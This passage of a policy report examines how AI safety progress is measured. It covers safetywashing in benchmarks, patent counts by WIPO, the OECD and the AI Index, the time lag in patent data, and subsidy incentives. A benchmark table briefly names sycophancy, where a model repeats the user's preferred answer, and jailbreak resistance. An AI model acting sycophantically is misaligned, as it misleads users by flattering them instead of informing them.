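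They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine these into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. For each safety test, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that test and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

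| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles text puzzles designed to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
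| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the tests of general ability was 67.5 per cent. By that standard, the first three safety tests measure much the same thing as a test of general ability. Ren and colleagues found this for around half of the safety tests they examined. They call it "safetywashing" when gains in capability are presented as progress on safety. A company can do this without any new safety method, by training a larger model.

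The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, also improves with accuracy. In its simplest form, it is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

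A safety property can be important even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should leave such problems to general progress and work on those that persist or get worse as models grow. They also point out that the more capable models in their tests knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so a rise in truthfulness does not show that overall risk has fallen.

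This finding makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement to attribute to patented methods. Suppose companies patent many methods for making chatbots truthful while scores on TruthfulQA rise. An analyst who used those scores as the performance history would credit the patents with gains that came mostly from larger models. Testing the same model with and without each method would avoid this error. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such a rule voluntarily, because it is easy to ignore, but a regulator who commissions the tests could require it.

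The study does not cover interpretability or the detection of unusual inputs, which is a large part of monitoring, because neither had well-established benchmarks. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations, so Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison regularly.

### Improvement in jumps

Even an accurate long-term rate may not help much in predicting the next few years. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million catalogue records to track the best available electronic components, such as memory chips, year by year. It looked for advances of at least 26 per cent between one observation and the next on 29 measures of performance. Of the 63 episodes of such advances, 49 (78 per cent) lasted only one year.

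They also looked at three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79 per cent of the improvement over the period. This figure is partly a result of how they chose the periods, since the first year had to have a large gain and the next two did not. The short episodes are better evidence that progress came in jumps.

A technology can improve in jumps and still grow exponentially over decades. If it improves tenfold in ten years, its average k is 23 per cent, even if it improves in only two of those years, by about 3.2-fold each time. However, a regulator who compared AI safety with AI capability over two years might see only whether one of them had jumped in that time.

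M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances in 204 measures of performance. One model used only the past record of the best products. Another added 20 indicators of the wider market, including the number of products and competition between manufacturers, and its forecasts were worse. When this larger model put the chance of an advance at between 20 and 30 per cent, one followed only 11 per cent of the time. The study covered components rather than AI systems, and it used product listings, which usually appear later than patents. Still, the result suggests that more data on activity won't necessarily help predict technical progress.

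### Safety patents as a share of AI patents

The ratio of safety patents to all AI patents compares amounts of patenting, so it can't show how fast safety technology is improving relative to AI as a whole. A regulator without a performance measure might still use it and take a rising ratio as a sign that safety is catching up.

Consider an invented case in which attackers develop new ways to get harmful answers from chatbots:

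| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI patents | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety patents | 200 | 800 |
| Ratio | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful requests using old methods | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of these blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful requests using new methods | 0 | 500,000 |
| Share of these blocked | – | 80% |
| Share of all harmful requests blocked | 95% | 89.5% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 50,000 | 105,000 |

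The ratio doubles, and so does the number of harmful requests that get through. The safety patents may describe real improvements, since the filters now let through only 1 per cent of the old attacks, down from 5 per cent. A benchmark of only old attacks would show this progress but not the decline in overall protection.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If companies filed 2,000 fewer patents on AI for farming and advertising in the first year, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent without any new safety methods. It could also fall while protection improved, for example if companies published their best defences without patenting them, as OpenAI did with its work on human-feedback training.

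The ratio measures the share of AI patenting that goes to safety, which may be useful to an official who sets research budgets. To measure relative progress, the official would need to test old and new filters on the same model against both old and new attacks. In the invented case, if the first year's filter would have blocked only 60 per cent of the new attacks and the current one blocks 80 per cent, safety technology has improved, but attackers have improved faster.

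## How international bodies monitor AI through patents

Officials can often compare countries or follow a trend in AI using published figures instead of commissioning a patent search. WIPO, the OECD and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, all publish patent counts or methods for producing them. They count AI patents in general or patents on generative AI, so their figures are of little use for measuring safety technology. But governments would probably use similar methods if they began monitoring safety patents, and the existing figures show how much the choice of measure matters.

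### WIPO's count of generative AI

The number of published patent families on generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025, with most of the increase in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026). More families were published in the last two years than in the decade before. Generative AI accounted for 8.7 per cent of the more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025, up from 6.1 per cent in 2023.

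WIPO's analysts find generative AI patents in two stages, described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). To miss as few as possible, they first combine searches by keyword and classification code with 97 short prompts for an AI search tool, such as "generative artificial intelligence for drug creation". These searches also return many irrelevant patents, so a language model trained on examples then separates generative AI from related technologies, such as AI that only recognises images. In a test on a sample, this classifier had a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent.

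If those rates still held in 2025, the true number of families would be 37,808 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 33,600. The true number could be higher, because the recall figure covers only the second stage and excludes patents that the searches never found.

The 2026 update gives no new test scores, although the field's vocabulary has changed. Patent families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to more than 14,100 in 2025. Those on "autoregressive models", which generate text one piece at a time, rose only from 126 to 557, even though large language models work this way. WIPO thinks applicants have switched to the newer term. A classifier trained on older patents could now make different errors, though these are unlikely to explain a doubling in one year.

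WIPO counts patent families regardless of their legal status, so its total includes applications that an office has refused or may still refuse. The data company IFI CLAIMS, one of WIPO's sources, counts grants instead. Its press release *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, about a quarter of WIPO's number of published AI families. In the United States, AI grants were about 7 per cent lower than in 2023. An official could describe American AI patenting as growing rapidly or declining slightly, depending on the source.

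International patent families in generative AI, meaning those published in at least two jurisdictions, rose by 71 per cent from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025. All generative AI families increased by about 170 per cent over the same period, so the international share fell from about 14 per cent to about 9 per cent.

WIPO attributes the low share of international patent families partly to the large number from China, where applicants file most of their patents only at home. It also notes that many applicants file at home first and abroad later, so some recent families will still become international. The fall in the share is therefore partly due to truncation, since families published in 2023 have had two more years than the latest ones to reach a second country. For a fair comparison, an analyst would count each year's families at the same age, for example 12 months after first publication.

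### How one company changed Japan's figures

SoftBank's filings account for most of Japan's rise, the fastest among the leading countries in WIPO's count. The table shows Japan's figures without the 2,978 patent families that SoftBank published in 2024 and 2025. The calculation assumes that all of them were published in 2025 and had inventors in Japan.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
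|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 398 | 3,835 | 210% |
| Japan without SoftBank | 398 | about 860 | about 47% |
| United States | about 1,185 | about 4,380 | 92% |
| World | about 14,000 | 37,808 | about 64% |
| World without SoftBank | about 14,000 | about 34,830 | about 58% |

Without SoftBank, Japan would have grown more slowly than the world as a whole. The 210 per cent growth therefore largely reflects one company's filing decisions, not the success of a national AI programme. WIPO acknowledges this effect and links the filings to SoftBank's investments in data centres and its own language model, though the filing count alone is not enough to confirm that explanation.

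National figures for safety technology would be even more sensitive to a single applicant's filings, because the totals are smaller. If a country had 200 safety patent families and one company filed 100 more, the country's total would rise by half. Publishing growth rates with and without the largest applicant would be an easy safeguard.

### Which country leads?

China owns by far the most AI patents, but other measures put the United States or the European Union first. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) compares countries using patent data from the AI Index, whose team finds AI patents by keyword and classification code in the European Patent Office's worldwide database. The study covers patents granted from 2010 to 2023 and links them to the companies and universities that applied for them.

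It also counts how often later patents cite each country's AI patents and shows where those later patents come from. The table uses this breakdown for the five largest owners. "Foreign citations" excludes citations from a country's own patents.

| | AI patents granted | Citations from all five | Foreign citations | Foreign citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 634,169 | 43,552 | 0.2 |
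| United States | 80,371 | 1,042,017 | 282,701 | 3.5 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 119,129 | 70,612 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 198,219 | 120,943 | 3.3 |
| European Union | 16,689 | 119,061 | 99,563 | 6.0 |

China leads in patents, the United States in citations, and the European Union in foreign citations per patent. China falls from first place to last when only foreign citations count, because 93 per cent of the citations to its AI patents in this table come from other Chinese patents.

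*Owning the Intelligence* interprets the American lead as evidence of greater technological influence and better patents. About 15 per cent of American AI patents have no citations, compared with about 37 per cent of Chinese and 40 per cent of South Korean ones. The researchers suggest that China's portfolio may contain more small improvements.

Factors other than quality may explain part of the gap. Foreign examiners may overlook patents written in Chinese, and many Chinese patents are too recent to have collected citations. American applicants must disclose earlier work, which adds references to their patents, mostly to other American patents. The European Union's score is high partly because the measure excludes domestic citations. American patents lose all citations from the huge American portfolio, while European patents keep those from both the American and Chinese portfolios.

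The researchers warn against treating citations as a general measure of patent quality. They point to earlier work which found that citations, renewals and stock market reactions often give conflicting results about which patents are good.

The study also measures specialisation, which is AI patents as a share of all a country's patents. It was about 9 per cent for the United States and 2 per cent for China, which again reverses the order. However, the American figure is calculated from a total of 933,528 patents over 14 years, or about 67,000 a year. That seems low for a country whose patent office received more than 600,000 applications in 2024, even allowing for refusals and foreign applicants, and if the total is too low, the American share is overstated.

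WIPO does not rank countries by international patent families. Its figures imply that Chinese inventors had between 24,000 and 30,000 generative AI families in 2025, and American inventors about 4,380. The United States would lead in international families if its applicants extended their patents abroad six or seven times as often as Chinese applicants do. That is quite possible, because Chinese applicants rarely file abroad, but only a published breakdown could confirm it.

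Organisations' publication rankings can change just as sharply, depending on whether papers or citations are counted. In WIPO's 2024 report, OpenAI ranked 325th by number of generative AI papers, with only 48, but 13th by citations.

An official might use citation data to examine whether European countries learn from one another. *Owning the Intelligence* tests this with a gravity model, a method from trade economics that here predicts the number of citations between two countries from their size, the distance between them, and other features such as a shared language. A 1 per cent increase in either country's stock of AI patents was associated with about 0.7 per cent more citations. European Union membership had no clear effect once the model accounted for these features. This gives reason to doubt that political integration alone spreads AI knowledge, although patent citations miss much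 of the knowledge that companies exchange.

### Is safety one of WIPO's categories?

WIPO has no category for AI safety technology. The 2026 update divides patents by type of model and by type of data, such as text, images or computer code. The 2024 report also sorted them into 21 areas of application, from life sciences to agriculture.

Of these categories, the closest to AI safety by name is "Security", with 2,226 families from 2014 to 2023. Its search terms include "surveillance", "computer forensics", "biometrics" and "cybersecurity", so it mainly covers AI used to protect something other than the AI itself. A patent for a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for a weapon would be included only if it used one of the search terms or had a computer security code. Otherwise it would probably fall under "software/other applications", a catch-all for patents without a specific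 use, which holds more than half of the 54,000 families that WIPO counted for the decade.

Some safety patents might end up under the wrong type of model. A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks, one that produces images and one that is trained to detect that they are artificial. WIPO's search for these networks accepts patents in which "adversarial" appears close to "neural network". The phrase "adversarial attacks on neural networks" would also match, although it describes a threat to a model. The classifier should reject most patents on defences against such attacks, but WIPO could count any that remained as patents on image generators.

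The prompts do not mention safety, robustness or interpretability either, though there are prompts for fact-checking, "AI understanding", memes and tattoos. A general prompt could still find patents on safety, because the prompts serve only to find generative AI patents. The 2024 report does discuss deepfakes, false answers from chatbots and the need to monitor models and protect them from attack in a chapter on wider concerns, but WIPO does not count the patents that address these topics there.

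An analyst could add a safety category by running a second classifier over WIPO's collection, which now contains roughly 110,000 patent families. The category would still cover only part of AI safety. For example, the detector for altered images protects a system that recognises images and does not generate anything, so WIPO's method probably excludes it from the collection.

### The OECD's method for all AI patents

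The OECD has developed a method that covers all of AI and is easier to keep up to date. *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025), by Dernis, Aranda and colleagues, combines groups of CPC codes with a list of AI keywords and phrases. It builds on earlier definitions by WIPO, the USPTO and the OECD itself, and adds keywords to capture recent trends. The team revised the method after experts validated the results. An earlier OECD study had used keywords and codes to identify "core" AI technologies among American patents from 2000 to 2018.

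Requiring both a code and a keyword can remove false matches that either would produce alone. The keyword "transformer" finds patents on the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it also finds patents on electrical equipment, which requiring a computing code would remove. A code for image analysis covers ordinary scanners as well as AI, and requiring a keyword such as "neural network" would exclude the scanners. However, requiring both lowers recall, since it would miss a patent that has the right code but unusual wording.

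Expert validation is a weak test of recall because a specialist can easily see that a keyword is too broad, but may not think of a term that only a few companies use. Independent tests are important because *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* reports substantial limits in the performance of widely used approaches. Its own models performed better than the USPTO's, according to the researchers who built them.

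Regular updates to the keyword list keep the method useful as technology changes, but they can create false trends. Suppose an old list matches 1,000 patents a year and a new list matches 1,200 in the same years. If the OECD applied the new list only from 2026 onwards, the series would jump by 20 per cent even if the rate of patenting had not changed. Applying each new list to all earlier years as well avoids this, but it changes the figures already published for those years.

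The OECD's summary of the method mentions the surge in generative AI but not safety. Even if the keyword list included "adversarial robustness", the term would only help identify a patent as AI. To count safety patents, the OECD would have to label and test safety terms separately. This is realistic because the method is easy to update, and a small group of experts could draw up a first list from the search terms that Toner and Acharya used for papers.

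### Who uses the figures, and for what

Official statisticians use patents to estimate spending on AI. National accounts record how much a country invests in software or telecommunications equipment, but not how much of that investment is for AI. In *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the OECD estimates this share for European Union countries using "AI intensity coefficients", which it derives from patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics.

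If a hypothetical country invests €10 billion in telecommunications equipment and patents suggest that 3 per cent of this technology involves AI, its estimated AI investment is €300 million. If a loose keyword search raises that share to 4.5 per cent, the estimate rises to €450 million. Any error in the patent search carries over into the investment figure, where few readers would suspect it. The method also assumes that AI's share of patents resembles its share of spending, which may be wrong in fields where companies buy much more AI than they invent.

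Patents can also inform skills planning, though less directly. For *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a research programme supported by the British government, Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio (2026) searched American patents for 41 keywords and treated each keyword as a sign of a body of knowledge. If patents often mention "machine learning" and "robotics" together, for instance, workers may need both. AI patents rose from 5.2 per cent of all patents in 2014 to 20.3 per cent in 2023.

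The researchers regard patents as a leading indicator because companies file them before a technology is widely used. They suggest that the results could inform businesses, educational institutions and students, and propose a "watch list" of AI developments in competitor countries. The report states that its findings and recommendations do not represent government policy, so although it is evidence that the British government paid for such an analysis, it does not show that the analysis changed a training programme.

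None of the 41 keywords concerns safety. An education ministry that relied on them would see growing demand for knowledge of chatbots and neural networks, but none for people who can test models or defend them against attacks. The keyword "algorithm" appears in 65 per cent of the AI patents from 2023, but is a weak sign of AI on its own.

Other uses of patent monitoring are still only hoped for. When WIPO published its first generative AI report, Director General Daren Tang said the analysis could help policymakers shape the technology for the common benefit, according to *China-Based Inventors Filing Most GenAI Patents, WIPO Data Shows*, a notice on the eTrade for all website. In the 2026 update, WIPO tells policymakers that monitoring patents will remain essential. Neither statement identifies a law, budget or programme that depended on the figures. *Owning the Intelligence* also addresses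 a policy question, the European debate on technological sovereignty, but it is academic research.

It is unlikely that anyone has yet based a decision on counts of safety patents, because no reliable overall count seems to exist. Counts of safety papers do exist, and a government could cite ETO's figure of about 2 per cent to argue for more research funding. This would not prove that the figure influenced the government's decision, since officials often add figures to support decisions they have already made. A mention in the International AI Safety Report would not prove influence either, because experts write the report to inform governments, and it does not set policy. A budget document showing that officials used the count to choose between two options would be better evidence.

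### How old the newest figures are

WIPO published its update on 14 July 2026, as Brachmann (2026) reports in *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling*. The update covers patent families that became public by the end of 2025. Because patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, most of these families date from June 2024 or earlier, so the figures were already two years behind when they came out.

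The update's introduction describes OpenAI's o1, a model that works through problems step by step, and the efficient models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. Since o1 appeared in late 2024, most patent applications that companies filed in response to either are missing from the count. Some are probably included, because China's patent office publishes many applications sooner than 18 months after filing.

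The British skills study has a longer delay, since it appeared in January 2026 but its data end in November 2023. Only 122 of the 65,852 AI patents from 2023 mention large language models. If the researchers dated patents by publication, most of these inventions came before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would explain the low count. A college that planned its courses from this table would have given low priority to chatbots based on large language models.

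If a company files a patent on a new defence for AI agents in November 2026, an annual report like WIPO's would probably not include it until mid-2029. Developers now release new models within months or even weeks of one another, so the company would have replaced its model several times by then. Regulators therefore can't use patent counts from these reports to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. The counts are better suited to tracking long-term trends, such as which industries have adopted a type of safety method over the past decade.

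### When a count becomes a target

Governments that reward patents can change the counts they use to measure success, because a subsidy that covers an applicant's costs makes it worthwhile to file for an invention with no commercial value. Local governments in China subsidised patent applications for years. In 2021, the national patent office ordered an end to these subsidies, and to payments for granted patents by 2025.

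The AI Index data cover patents granted from 2010 to 2023, so many of the Chinese ones date from the years when China subsidized patents. But most of the patent families that WIPO counted in 2025 date from 2023 or 2024, after application subsidies were supposed to have ended. China's continued growth in WIPO's data therefore can't come mainly from those payments, unless local governments kept them under another name. Other incentives may remain, for example if universities consider patents when they promote staff.

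The citation data are consistent with China having many low-value patents, but they do not prove that subsidies caused this. Language and a focus on the home market would also lead to few foreign citations. Universities and other educational bodies hold 18 per cent of AI patents in the AI Index data but less than 3 per cent of those in Europe, and many of the leading university applicants are Chinese. Their prominence could reflect rewards for filing or the strength of public research in China. A stronger test would compare Chinese regions that ended subsidies at different times and see whether filings fell while citations per patent rose.

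A target for safety patents would be easy to meet without making any system safer. Suppose a government offers €5,000 for each new safety patent family. The company with the detector could file separately for blurring, rotating, cropping and changing the colours of the image. If the four applications share no first filing, they count as four families and earn the company €20,000 for essentially one idea. The company could also add a sentence about safety to patents on ordinary image recognition, since reviewers would probably have only the text to go by.

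Rewarding only international patent families would make this more expensive, because the company would have to pay to file in a second country. But it would also disadvantage small companies that sell only at home, and officials would have to wait longer for the results. A government that wants more safety technology could instead pay for methods that pass an independent test, whether or not anyone patents them.

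### Patents and safeguards in use

Like other patent data, WIPO's counts don't show whether companies use their inventions or how well the inventions work. The ranking of patent owners is also a poor guide to which companies a regulator should examine. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, holds 1,144 generative AI patent families, and WIPO connects its recent growth with uses such as planning and maintaining power grids. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 35 patent filings in late 2025. A Chinese insurance group and several universities also rank far above OpenAI.
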